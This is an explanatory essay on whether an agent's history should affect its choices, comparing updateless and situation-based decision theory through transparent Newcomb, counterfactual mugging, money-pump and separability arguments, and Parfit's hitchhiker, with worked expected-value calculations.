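# Should the way an agent came to face a choice affect what it chooses? The dispute between updateless and situation-based decision making

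## The question, and when the two ways of choosing come apart

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with certain beliefs and values ought to choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. One open dispute is whether the way an agent came to face a choice should affect what it chooses. For example, an agent sometimes faces a threat, an offer or a prize only because someone predicted how it would respond. According to the situation-based view, the agent should choose based only on its current options, beliefs and values, so the prediction matters only as information. According to the updateless view, also called policy-based, the agent should follow whichever general rule for responding was best before it learned what situation it was in, even when following that rule now is certain to leave it worse off.

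The clearest test is a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, depending on what a predictor did earlier. A predictor is someone who forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. She put the million in if and only if she expected the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. Her forecasts are right 99% of the time, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the boxes. The agent sees the million and can take both boxes or only the one with the million.

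The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, holds that the rational choice is to take both boxes, because that guarantees $1,000 more. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, hold that the agent should leave the thousand, even though it is certain that the other box is full. They agree about the facts. Schwarz grants that almost everyone who takes one box ends up with a million dollars and that most of those who take both leave with a thousand, but he still thinks it is irrational to take only one.

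Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability if the agent takes the option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who assigns a utility of 0 to a holiday in Amsterdam and 1 to a holiday in Cardiff. A lottery ticket with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam then has an expected utility of 3/4. If she would be equally happy with the ticket or a week in Bangkok, Bangkok also has a utility of 3/4. The box problems use dollars in place of utility.

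Suppose someone is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Before she looks out of the window, she believes that the sky is dark on 30% of mornings, and that it rains on 80% of dark mornings and 10% of clear ones. These probabilities, which she holds before the observation, are her prior, and they imply a 31% chance of rain. When she sees a dark sky, she updates by raising the chance of rain to 80% and giving no further weight to the possibility of a clear morning. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation she might observe, such as "carry the umbrella if the sky is dark, leave it if the sky is clear" or "always carry it".

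### History as evidence and history as a reason

Both sides let the past count as evidence. Suppose a dealer offers a car at half the usual price. The price may be low because the gearbox is failing, so a sensible buyer considers that possibility. She hires a mechanic, who finds the car sound, and she keeps asking questions until she knows everything about the car that could matter to her. At that point, she would learn nothing more that matters about the car by finding out why the price is low. She buys it, and both views allow this choice.

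The agent who looks at a full box is in the same position as the buyer after the inspection. The predictor's record was good evidence about the contents, but the agent can now see them. The record doesn't bear on anything later either, if we stipulate that the agent will never face such a choice again. Schwarz makes the same stipulation in a similar case, where a blackmailer has forecast how her victim will respond, so that the victim's response is useless as a signal. If the agent still leaves the thousand, it is giving the history weight beyond its value as evidence. The million is there because the predictor expected the agent to leave the thousand, and the agent treats that as relevant to its choice. Schwarz asks "How is that even relevant?" about the corresponding reasoning in the blackmail case.

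An updateless agent might describe itself as following the best available rule for full boxes, rather than as honouring the past. It would say that learning which case has come up is no reason to rate that rule lower. On either description, the disagreement is over what the agent should choose once it has learned everything relevant about its situation, not over how much to infer from a predictor's track record.

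### When the best policy is made of the best acts

The updateless view has an exact form, and it is worth going through slowly, because it also shows why the dispute so seldom surfaces in daily life:

EU(policy) = Σ P(o | policy) × EU(at o | policy), summed over all observations o

A policy's expected utility under the prior is a sum over everything the agent might observe. Each term is the probability of an observation given the policy, multiplied by the agent's expected utility given that observation and the policy. An updateless agent follows the policy with the highest total. A situation-based agent waits until it has made an observation, then picks the act with the highest expected utility given that observation. It ignores the other terms because they concern situations it now knows it is not in.

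Go back to the umbrella. Say that carrying it costs 2 units of utility and getting wet costs 10. On a dark morning, carrying it comes to −2 and leaving it to −8. On a clear morning the figures are −2 and −1. The sky is dark on 30% of mornings whatever her policy on umbrellas may be, and how she fares on a dark morning has nothing to do with what she would have done on a clear one. So the formula becomes

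0.3 × (result on a dark morning) + 0.7 × (result on a clear morning),

and she gets the largest total by making each part as large as it can be, separately. She carries the umbrella under a dark sky and leaves it under a clear one, for a total of −1.3. Always carrying it comes to −2, never carrying it to −3.1, and carrying it only on clear mornings to −3.8. Someone who had never heard of policies, and who simply did the best thing each morning after looking out of the window, would behave in exactly the same way.

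In general, the two views agree if neither the probability of an observation nor the expected utility at that observation depends on what the agent would do at other observations. Each term in the sum then contains only one thing the agent controls, its act at that observation, so the best policy picks the best act at every observation that has any chance of occurring. This condition also rules out cases where the probability of an observation depends on the agent's act at that same observation. Probabilities add up to one, so an act that makes one observation more likely makes some other observation less likely, and the probability of that other observation then depends on what the agent would do elsewhere.

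The two ways of choosing also agree in ordinary chains of choices. A student who studies hard raises her odds of later getting a job offer, so her earlier choices affect which situations she faces. But the studying is over by the time the offer arrives. How she answers the offer had no effect on whether she got it, unless somebody was guessing what her answer would be.

### The two ways they separate

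The agreement breaks down when the agent's response to one situation affects how likely the various situations are. Transparent boxes are such a case. Consider an agent whose policy is to leave the thousand if the other box is full and to take whatever there is if it is empty. With probability 0.99 the predictor reads it correctly and puts the million in. With probability 0.01 she makes a mistake, and the agent has to settle for the thousand:

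0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

An agent whose policy is to take both boxes in every case sees a million only when the predictor slips:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives these two totals. It helps to consider the two remaining policies as well, though both are a little foolish.

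| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Chance that it is full | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the thousand | Take the thousand | 99% | $990,010 |
| Leave the thousand | Leave the thousand | 99% | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take the thousand | 1% | $11,000 |
| Take both | Leave the thousand | 1% | $10,010 |

What the agent would do with an empty box affects only its winnings when the box is empty, so there the best policy contains the best act, as with the umbrella. What it would do with a full box changes the chance of finding one, which is 1% if it would take both boxes and 99% if it would leave the thousand. That shift accounts for the whole gap. An agent that sees a full box always loses exactly $1,000 by leaving the thousand, and leaving it gains nothing whatever the agent sees. Of a hundred agents who take both boxes, on average one gets $1,001,000, more than anyone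 in the other group, and ninety-nine get $1,000 each.

Before the agent learns which situation it is in (ex ante), the policy of leaving the thousand is worth $979,010 more than the policy of taking both boxes. After the agent has seen the full box (ex post), leaving the thousand simply loses it $1,000. Both calculations are correct. Nobody denies that an agent should bind itself beforehand to leave the thousand if it can, and MacDermott and colleagues point out that even an agent intent on taking both boxes would accept the chance to do so. The hard case is an agent that did not bind itself and now has the million in front of it.

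Updateless agents have no general preference for leaving money behind. If the predictor were replaced by a machine that filled the box 99 times in 100, regardless of who was about to open it, taking both would have an expected value of $991,000, while leaving the thousand would still have an expected value of $990,010. Taking both would then be the better choice according to the formula, and every party to the dispute agrees.

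With these sums, the policy of leaving the thousand does better on average once the predictor's accuracy passes about 50.03%, which is barely better than chance. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) make a similar point about the original Newcomb's problem in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, and conclude that problems like it are fairly common. Employers try to guess whether an employee will be trustworthy, and spouses whether a partner will be faithful, often with better than random success. Schwarz thinks that the box problems practically never arise in a world like ours, though he allows that cases structured like blackmail arguably arise often.

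The predictor's rule needs careful wording. Suppose she fills the box whenever she expects the agent to take one box, and the rule doesn't specify what the agent sees. An agent could then resolve to take both boxes if it sees the million and only the empty box if it doesn't. The predictor would be wrong whether she filled the box or left it empty, so no predictor following this rule can be reliable for every possible agent. MacDermott and colleagues describe two solutions. One is to stipulate that agents never follow such policies. The other, which they and Yudkowsky and Soares adopt, is to have the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a full box. The wording also affects the verdicts. Schwarz uses the first rule and takes his opponents to recommend leaving the thousand even when the other box is empty. If the predictor instead forecasts the response to a full box, his opponents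 would recommend taking the thousand in that case, for the reason shown in the table.

The two views can also recommend different choices when the agent's policy doesn't affect the probability of any observation, if its response in one situation changes what it receives in another. Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and after heads somebody pays the agent an amount *g* only if it would have given up an amount *c* after tails. The policy of giving up *c* costs *c* half the time and brings in *g* half the time, so it comes out ahead on average whenever *g* is larger than *c*. But once the agent has seen tails, it can no longer receive *g*. Decision theorists call the standard example counterfactual mugging. It is a harder case for the updateless view than the boxes, because an agent that pays after tails loses money and gets nothing in return, while an agent that leaves the thousand beside a full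 box still gets a million.

### Causal or evidential, updating or not

Most of the literature on Newcomb's problem addresses, or at least began with, a different question from this report's. In the original problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, the box that may hold the million is opaque, so the agent has to choose without seeing inside. Philosophers have never agreed on the answer. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one. The usual explanation of the split is that there are two competing theories of what it means for an act to have good prospects.

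Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it chooses the act with the highest expected utility when probabilities are conditional on the act. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary world in which a parasite makes people fond of cats and also makes them ill. Somebody hands the agent a kitten. Petting it is pleasant and cannot cause an infection, but people who pet kittens are more likely to have the parasite already. If the pleasure is worth 1 and the illness −20, and 30% of those who pet kittens are infected against 10% of those who don't, then the expected utility under EDT is 1 − 6 = −5 for petting and −2 for refraining, so the agent refrains. Under CDT, the chance of infection is the same either way, so petting is better by 1 and the agent pets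 the kitten.

The case is useful for telling the definitions apart but less useful as an argument against EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares, themselves critics of EDT, say the older version, which has smoking and a genetic lesion in place of the kitten and the parasite, treats the theory unfairly. In a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so the correlation that deters them from smoking would not exist.

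With an opaque box, EDT favours taking only that box. Conditional on taking one box, the million is there with probability 0.99, for an expected $990,000. Conditional on taking both, it is there with probability 0.01, for an expected $11,000. CDT favours taking both, because the act cannot change the agent's probability *p* that the opaque box is full. Taking one box is therefore worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is.

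An EDT agent takes one box here even though it updates on everything it sees. It has not seen inside the box, so its choice is still evidence about the contents. Someone who takes one box in the original problem may therefore be following the best policy, or may be a situation-based chooser who treats the choice as evidence, and an observer can't tell which from the choice alone. Making the box transparent removes this ambiguity. Once the EDT agent has seen the million, its choice provides no further evidence about the contents, so it compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does.

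*Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023), which recasts these problems in category theory, finds instead that EDT favours taking one box even when both are transparent. The calculation just given can't produce that result, because if the agent conditions on a full box and regards taking both as possible at all, taking both is worth $1,001,000. A model that favours one box must either rule out taking both when the box is full, as an infallible predictor would, or evaluate something other than the act given the observation.

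Decision theories differ on two independent questions. One is whether to evaluate options by what they cause or by what they indicate. The other is whether to evaluate acts after updating or policies without updating. MacDermott and colleagues classify theories by their answers and add a third problem, the twin prisoner's dilemma, which shows why both questions matter. Two agents with identical source code each decide whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating or seeing the other's move. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

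| | Opaque box | Full box in view | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, updating | Take both | Take both | Defect |
| EDT, updating | Take one | Take both | Cooperate |
| CDT, updateless | Take one | Take one | Defect |
| EDT, updateless | Take one | Take one | Cooperate |

Only the middle column separates the theories by whether they update. The last column separates causal from evidential reasoning. Changing one agent's policy has no physical effect on its twin's, so a causal reasoner defects whether or not it updates. The best-known updateless proposals, Wei Dai's updateless decision theory and Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, also aim to cooperate with the twin.

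The agent is called "updateless" because it picks its policy before it updates on what it observes, as Soares and Fallenstein explain in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). MacDermott and colleagues stress that thinking in terms of policies is not enough by itself. If an agent first conditions on the box being full and then compares policies, it scores each policy only in cases where the box is full, and the policy of taking both boxes again comes out $1,000 ahead.

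The words "given the policy" in the formula raise the choice between cause and evidence again. P(o | policy) can mean the probability of the observation among agents who happen to have that policy, or the probability the observation would have if somebody gave the agent that policy and changed nothing earlier. The two readings agree if the predictor works by examining the policy itself, but may differ if it works in some other way. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, shows how much this difference matters in the opaque problem. He imagines a policy-maker who could switch a whole population from EDT to CDT, and writes Δ for the resulting rise in the probability that the predictor forecasts "both boxes". CDT then gives the higher average winnings exactly when Δ is smaller than the small prize divided by the large one, which is 0.001 for the usual sums.

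A predictor who reads neural activity or eye movements may well detect a change in how people decide, in which case Δ will be far above that threshold. A predictor who uses only age, sex and education might still do well with the current population. But teaching people a different way of choosing changes none of those traits, so Δ is zero, and those who learn to take one box lose a thousand dollars. The $990,010 in the transparent case also depends on the predictor's forecast changing with the agent's policy, and a record of 99% accuracy does not by itself show that it would.

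## The case for choosing by the present situation alone

People who hold the situation-based view accept that the predictor's forecast can change with the agent's policy, so that agents who would leave the thousand find the box full far more often. They still recommend taking both boxes. Their arguments include a point about what it means to choose and a general principle about decisions made over time. That principle also supports a well-known argument for maximising expected utility, which the updateless view relies on too.

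### Only what is still open

An agent's choice settles which of several things will happen. Whatever has already happened is the same whichever option the agent takes, so it can't be a reason to prefer one option over another. Schwarz makes this point about blackmail. Once the victim has received the threat, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," even though the victim would have been better off never receiving it.

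The argument has two premises. An agent should compare only the options it can still bring about, and it should compare them by what would happen if it took each one. An agent that sees a full box can take either $1,000,000 or $1,001,000. Its willingness to leave the extra $1,000 behind may well be why it found the box full. But it can no longer find the box empty, so avoiding an empty box can't be a reason for what it does now.

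Schwarz assumes that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but can make mistakes. A blackmailer who never erred would never threaten a victim who was going to refuse, so it would be hard to say what such a victim should think on receiving a threat. If the blackmailer sometimes errs, even a victim who is sure to refuse may receive a threat, and will then be worse off for refusing.

Schwarz also objects to how Yudkowsky and Soares evaluate acts. The usual method is to imagine performing the act and ask what would follow. A person can refuse a threat only after receiving one, so every imagined case of refusing includes a threat. But the benefit Yudkowsky and Soares see in refusing comes from cases where no threat arrives, so there is nothing to refuse. Schwarz concludes that they are evaluating the supposition that their decision theory recommends refusing, rather than the act itself, and that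 they should say so openly.

An updateless reasoner can accept most of this argument, but it rejects the premise that agents should compare open options by what would happen if they took each one. It holds that an act is right if the best policy contains it. Schwarz's point about openness shows that nobody already facing a threat can choose to have escaped it, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should rank its remaining options by their results or by the policies they belong to. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises that both accept.

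### When every outcome is certain

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher MacAskill proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which many people find hard to deny. It requires an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of the utility of each act to choose the act with the highest utility. MacAskill thinks that any plausible decision theory must satisfy this principle, because an agent doesn't need a theory of risk to compare known amounts.

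The principle is appealing partly because it assumes little. Cautious people and gamblers can both accept it, and so can causal and evidential decision theorists, provided they update on what they see. An agent that follows functional decision theory violates the principle by leaving the $1,000 beside a full box and, in MacAskill's example, by knowingly burning to death to save $100.

One objection is that nobody is ever certain, so the principle would never apply. A careful reasoner always leaves some small probability that her eyes have deceived her. MacAskill replies that whether anyone is certain depends on what counts as evidence, since a person gives probability 1 to any proposition that is part of her evidence. He adds that one could write a very similar principle for agents who are only nearly certain.

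The second answer is harder to carry out than it sounds. Suppose that one glance in ten thousand misreads the box, showing a million that isn't there or missing one that is. A causal reasoner can ignore this and take both boxes, as it does when the box is opaque. An evidential reasoner can't. Agents who take both boxes seldom face full ones, so a larger share of the millions they think they see are misreadings. If the box looks full to such an agent, the chance that it really is full is

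(0.01 × 0.9999) / (0.01 × 0.9999 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 99.02%

For an agent who leaves the thousand, the same calculation puts the chance of getting the million above 99.999%. That is almost one percentage point higher, a difference worth about $9,800, so an evidential reasoner who isn't quite sure of its eyesight would leave the thousand. It goes back to taking both only when misreadings are rarer than about one in 100,000.

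A principle for agents who are nearly certain of the facts must therefore either apply only when the remaining doubt is too small to affect the comparison between acts, or require the agent to take any act that is better whatever the facts turn out to be. The second requirement is much stronger, and evidential decision theorists already reject it in the original Newcomb's problem.

The everyday examples that make the principle seem obvious can't favour one view over the other. When someone chooses between two cheques on a table, for instance, nobody has set the amounts by forecasting her choice, so an updateless agent would also pick the larger one. The examples that could favour one view are the ones in dispute. Someone who still finds the principle obvious in front of a full box has a good reason to hold the situation-based view, but the principle gives anyone else little reason to change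 their mind.

### The comparison with sunk costs

A sunk cost is one that a person can't recover, whatever she does next. Suppose a woman pays $60 for a concert ticket that she can't return, then wakes up on the day of the concert with a cold. An evening at home would now be worth $20 more to her than the concert. She should stay at home, because the $60 is gone either way. If she goes to get her money's worth, she makes herself worse off by another $20.

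The situation-based view treats leaving the thousand as a similar mistake. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) extends the idea of sunk costs from money already spent to opportunities already lost. If a person could once have kept something for free but no longer can, she should treat the lost opportunity as a sunk cost, and it may then be rational for her to pay for the thing.

The concert-goer and the agent who leaves the thousand both accept less than they could have because of something that no present act can change. But the concert-goer's choice is a losing policy. If she has a cold on one concert day in ten, a policy of going anyway costs her $20 on those days, an average of $2 per concert. It gains her nothing on the other days, because her ticket costs $60 whatever she would do with a cold. An updateless agent in her place would therefore stay in bed too.

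Now suppose that the promoter dislikes empty seats, can tell which buyers would turn up even with a cold, and charges them $30 instead of $60. The policy of going anyway now saves $30 per concert and costs $2 on average, a net gain of $28. But if the woman has a cold on the day, she already has her discount and would still be $20 better off at home. She should stay home on the situation-based view and go on the updateless view.

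So the charge of honouring sunk costs doesn't quite fit the updateless agent. Someone who goes to get her money's worth follows a policy that loses money on average, which is a mistake on both views. The updateless agent goes because she is the kind of buyer who gets the discount, and that policy leaves her better off on average. A situation-based theorist can answer that the discount is now as sunk as the price, since she keeps it whatever she does. That is true, but it repeats the argument about open options, and the comparison with sunk costs only makes that argument feel familiar without adding support for it.

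### Separability

A general principle that covered all these cases would give the view a firmer basis than a collection of examples. One such principle, separability, is stated in terms of a decision tree, which is a diagram of a problem that unfolds over time. The tree branches wherever the agent makes a choice or chance intervenes, and each path through it ends in an outcome. According to separability, whether an option at some point in the tree is rational doesn't depend on any part of the tree that the agent can't reach from there.

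*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) retells a story by the statistician Leonard Savage that shows the appeal of this way of thinking. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to have a radio put in, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trivial. Then he reflects that if he already owned the car, he would certainly not spend $93.85 on a radio for it, and he concludes that he was about to make a mistake.

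Hammond, an economist, had shown in 1988 how much follows from principles of this kind. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, posted a plain-language summary of the theorems that an AI model wrote and Hammond endorsed. They concern a rule that marks at least one option as acceptable at every choice point of every tree, and they place these conditions on it:

- Only consequences matter. If two trees put the same consequences within the agent's reach, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both, however differently the trees branch.
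- How the agent got to a choice point makes no difference. If somebody cuts off the part of the tree that still lies ahead and presents it as a separate problem, the rule marks the same options as before. This is the condition that corresponds to separability.
- The rule applies to every finite tree that one could build with the consequences in question.
- A small change in the odds never makes an acceptable option suddenly unacceptable.
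- If the state of the world makes no difference to what the agent receives, it makes no difference to the choice.

An agent that meets the first three conditions behaves as if it could compare any two prospects (a prospect is a range of possible outcomes with their probabilities), and its preferences never run in a circle. Its preferences also satisfy a requirement called independence. Suppose someone prefers A to B and can have one of two lottery tickets, which have the same chance of winning and the same consolation prize. If one ticket's main prize is A and the other's is B, independence requires her to prefer the ticket that pays A. An agent that also meets the fourth condition maximises expected utility. If it meets the fifth as well, then under some technical assumptions it also acts as though it had definite probabilities for events whose odds nobody gave it.

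These theorems do not settle the dispute about predictors. Hammond makes the probabilities at each chance point part of the tree, so they are the same for every agent who faces it. In the transparent-box problem, the chance of a full box depends on what the agent would do on seeing one, so no single tree with fixed chances can represent the problem. An updateless theorist could therefore accept all of Hammond's conditions for ordinary trees and deny that they extend to trees in which somebody has forecast the choice. Defenders of the situation-based view do extend them, arguing that unreachable branches are just as unreachable when somebody has made a forecast.

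### Paying for something that was free

Gustafsson gives a money-pump argument for independence in which it is easy to see where separability is used. A money-pump argument is meant to show that someone with certain preferences would, in some situation, pay for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew every offer in advance.

Thoma (2018), in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, describes an agent named Frieda whose preferences make a good test. Frieda prefers $1 million for certain (A) to a 10/11 chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing (B). But she also prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The first of these gambles is equivalent to an 11% chance of B, and the second is an 11% chance of A. So Frieda prefers A to B, yet she prefers an 11% chance of B to an 11% chance of A. Her preferences come from a problem the economist Maurice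 Allais published in 1953, and they don't seem obviously foolish.

At the start, Frieda holds the gamble on B and has paid nothing for it. A draw will give her an 11% chance of staying in; otherwise she goes home with nothing. If she stays in, somebody will offer to swap her B for A. Before the draw, an exploiter offers her the gamble on B with no later offer of a swap, for $10 that she must pay whatever happens.

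1. Frieda thinks about what she would do if she stayed in. She prefers A to B, so she would accept the swap. This is where Gustafsson uses separability. Her choice at that point depends only on A and B, and it doesn't matter that she arrived there through a gamble that she wanted to be a gamble on B.
2. She infers that if she turns down the exploiter, what she really has is the gamble on A, an 11% chance of $1 million.
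3. The exploiter is offering her a 10% chance of $5 million, less $10. She prefers the gamble on B to the gamble on A by some margin, and we can assume that $10 is within it. If it isn't, the exploiter can ask for less. She pays.
4. Frieda could have kept the gamble on B for nothing by refusing both offers. Whatever happens in the draw, she ends up exactly $10 poorer than she would have been if she had followed that plan.

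Gustafsson's other explicit premises are that Frieda works backwards from her later choices, and that a rational agent who knows what is coming never pays an exploiter for something she could keep for free. He also assumes that preferences that would force a person into irrationality in one possible situation are irrational in every situation. This is a strong assumption, since it implies that Frieda is irrational even if she never meets an exploiter. The money pump works only against people whose preferences reverse outright, as hers do. To show that it is irrational to prefer A to B but be indifferent between the two gambles, Gustafsson needs further premises, some of which he defends with other money pumps. He completes the case for expected utility with an argument about small risks that he describes as almost a money pump.

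Without separability, the argument fails at step 1. When somebody offers Frieda the certain million, she could turn it down because keeping B was part of the plan she preferred at the start. If she expects to do that, she already has the gamble she wants and has no reason to pay the $10.

### What an updateless agent gives up

An updateless agent leaves the thousand because of what would have happened on branches it can no longer reach, so it has given up separability as a general principle and can't use Gustafsson's argument as it stands. But its formula ranks policies by expected utility, and it needs some reason to use that ranking instead of a more cautious rule. Schwarz makes a related complaint. Standard decision theories rest partly on theorems that derive expected utility from constraints on preference, and he asks which of these constraints Yudkowsky and Soares reject. They claim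 that one of the theorems carries over to their theory, but he doubts it.

An updateless theorist might naturally respond by keeping separability only for trees that contain no predictors. Nobody forecasts what Frieda will do, and an updateless agent that maximised expected utility would choose in her tree as separability requires. But the theorist needs a reason for the restricted principle. Situation-based theorists can say that branches Frieda can't reach no longer matter, but he can't. He might say instead that when nobody forecasts the agent's choices, the best policy is made up of the best acts. But this is true only if we score policies by adding up a separate contribution from each situation, and the argument was supposed to establish that we should. By Frieda's own preferences, her best policy is to keep B, but her best act once she has survived the draw is to swap it for A.

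Nor can an updateless agent appeal to the danger of exploitation. An agent that knows the whole tree in advance, chooses a complete plan and carries it out can avoid a sure loss by following a single rule. It never chooses a plan that would leave it worse off than some other available plan in every possible case. A series of offers in that tree could lead it into a sure loss only if it followed a plan that the rule excludes. Maximising expected utility fits this rule, but so do many ways of ranking plans that are more cautious. The agent can adopt independence as a basic assumption about policies, but it then has to defend the assumption on its own merits, and Frieda's preferences suggest that this will not be easy.

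The situation-based side may not be able to rely on the argument either. Thoma argues that being rational about means and ends doesn't require anyone to have separable preferences. Her case depends on which of Frieda's attitudes define Frieda's ends.

If they include her attitudes to gambles, then when Frieda survives the draw and takes the certain million, she gets the prospect she most wants of those still available. Her earlier preference concerned gambles that are no longer on offer, and nobody has shown that she did anything wrong. Thoma adds that if a liking for certain kinds of gamble can be an end in itself, even the most modest principles of choice fail, because a person who loved certainty enough could rationally prefer a safe option to a risky one that was better in every possible case.

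Suppose instead that only outcomes count as ends, and gambles are just ways of getting them. Then paying the $10 is a clear mistake, because it leaves Frieda with less money whatever happens. But she can avoid this sure loss without changing her preferences. She can refuse to pay the exploiter and accept the certain million later. Or she can turn down the million when the time comes, even though she prefers it, because her preference between two gambles no longer settles what she should choose. Thoma gives the example of a Cookie Monster that wants only cookies and has to decide whether to give up 40 of them for a 50% chance of 100. Its desire for cookies doesn't determine the answer, so either choice is reasonable.

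Gustafsson would reject this solution. He holds that a person's preferences over outcomes and gambles should already reflect everything she cares about, so it is irrational for her to act against them when she chooses. That rules out resolute choice, in which a person carries out an earlier plan that she would not now adopt. If he is right, separability supports both the situation-based view and expected utility, and defenders of the updateless view need a different argument for expected utility. If Thoma is right, separable preferences are one good way to avoid sure losses but not the only one, and neither side can use the money pump to show that everyone must maximise expected utility.

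### The mother's coin

In 1989 the economist Mark Machina gave an example in which paying attention to unreachable branches seems sensible. As Gustafsson retells it, a mother has two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and one treat that she can't divide. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either one directly. She tosses the coin, it lands heads, and Abigail gets the treat.

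Under separability, the mother's choice after the toss shouldn't depend on the toss having taken place. She can still give the treat to either child, and if she has the coin, she can also toss it again. These are her original options, and she preferred tossing. If the earlier toss doesn't count, she should keep tossing and never hand over the treat. It is reasonable for her to stop because Benjamin has had his chance, even though he can no longer win. Machina holds, in a passage that Thoma quotes, that a risk someone has borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", which is different from being irrelevant.

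The example is a version of one that Peter Diamond published in 1967. Bradley and Stefánsson defend the preference for tossing in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, arguing that chances can be valuable in themselves. A half chance of the treat may be worth more than half as much as the treat. If it is worth 0.6 of a treat to each child, for example, the toss provides a total value of 1.2 treats, compared with 1 for an outright gift.

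Defenders of separability reply that the example describes the outcomes incompletely. Gustafsson points out that the mother evidently cares about fairness, since she tossed a coin. Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is therefore a different outcome from Abigail getting it because her mother picked her. Once the coin has landed heads, the mother is choosing between a fair gift to Abigail and an unfair gift to Benjamin. She can prefer the fair one by considering only the outcomes ahead of her, so her choice is consistent with separability. Hammond's framework depends on the same move. According to the summary that Grilo posted, anything that ought to affect the decision has to be counted among the consequences, including regret, sunk costs and even the process of deciding.

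This reply needs a limit on what people can write into the outcomes, because without one no pattern of choice violates separability. An agent that leaves the thousand dollars could say that it prefers a million dollars won by doing what the predictor forecast to a slightly larger sum won by doing otherwise. It would then count as choosing by its present situation alone. To prevent this, Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same if rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. Fairness can therefore make two outcomes different, but having stuck to an earlier plan can't, because he thinks it irrational to care about that for its own sake. Applying this test requires a view about what people can reasonably care about, and Gustafsson acknowledges that relying on one departs from a purely formal decision theory.

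Thoma also worries about the extreme version of the reply, in which each outcome includes a full description of the gamble that led to it. She thinks that this misdescribes what people care about, and that it creates so many different outcomes that the theory can hardly constrain anyone's choices. The extreme version also fits poorly with Hammond's theorems, which require that every tree one could build with the given consequences be allowed, because a treat won in a fair toss can't appear at the end of a tree with no toss in it. Bradley and Stefánsson don't decide between writing chances into the outcomes and giving up the principle that options with equally good outcomes in every state are equally good.

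Machina's example supports the updateless view less than one might expect. The toss matters to the mother because she wants to treat her children fairly. The agent in front of the boxes, by stipulation, wants only money, so its outcomes include no comparable concern. One can consistently think that the mother should respect the toss and that the agent should take the extra thousand. But someone who thinks both can't defend taking the thousand by saying that the past never matters. They have to explain why a coin toss can give the mother a reason to prefer one child while a forecast can't give the agent a reason to leave the money, and that explanation will depend on what the mother and the agent each care about.

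## The case for acting on the best policy

Respect for the past gives an agent that wants only money no reason to leave the thousand. If leaving it is right, that must be because the policy with the highest expected winnings includes leaving it, and because that policy should still guide an agent that already knows what is in the boxes. Defenders of the updateless view often introduce the idea with a different story, about which more people agree with them.

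### The hitchhiker

Yudkowsky and Soares add numbers to a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A woman is dying in the desert when a driver stops. He will take her to town if she agrees to visit a cash machine there and give him $1,000. He can't make her pay once they arrive, but he can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying, and he drives off if he thinks she is. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to her. She agrees, he believes her, and they reach town. Should she now pay him?

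A CDT agent keeps the money, because paying in town causes nothing good. An EDT agent keeps it too, since she already knows she is safe and paying would be evidence only that she was $1,000 poorer. If these agents can foresee in the desert what they will do in town, they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will usually leave them behind.

To compare the two policies, count death as 0 and write *V* for the value of survival, *c* for the payment and *p* for the chance that the driver reads a hitchhiker correctly:

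Paying: *p* × (*V* − *c*) = 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010

Not paying: (1 − *p*) × *V* = 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Paying is the better policy whenever *p* is greater than *V* / (2*V* − *c*). With these figures the threshold is about 50.03%, the same as for the boxes. The threshold rises as the value of survival falls relative to the payment. It is about 52.6% for someone who values survival at $10,000 and about 66.7% for someone who values it at $2,000. If survival is worth $1,000, no driver is accurate enough to make paying the better policy.

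A single accuracy figure is enough only if the driver misjudges honest and dishonest people equally often, and he may not. In general, whether paying is the better policy depends on how much more often he rescues people who would pay than people who wouldn't. If he is soft-hearted and rescues 98% of those who would pay, paying is still better as long as he rescues fewer than about 97.9% of those who wouldn't.

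With the original figures, the policy of paying is worth $979,010 more than the policy of not paying, exactly the difference between the two main policies for the transparent boxes. Subtracting $1,000 from every outcome in the box problem gives the hitchhiker's outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the two problems are equivalent, yet some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. They suspect that the difference comes from how the problems are presented. One story draws attention to the money in the box and the other to a death in the desert, and refusing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust.

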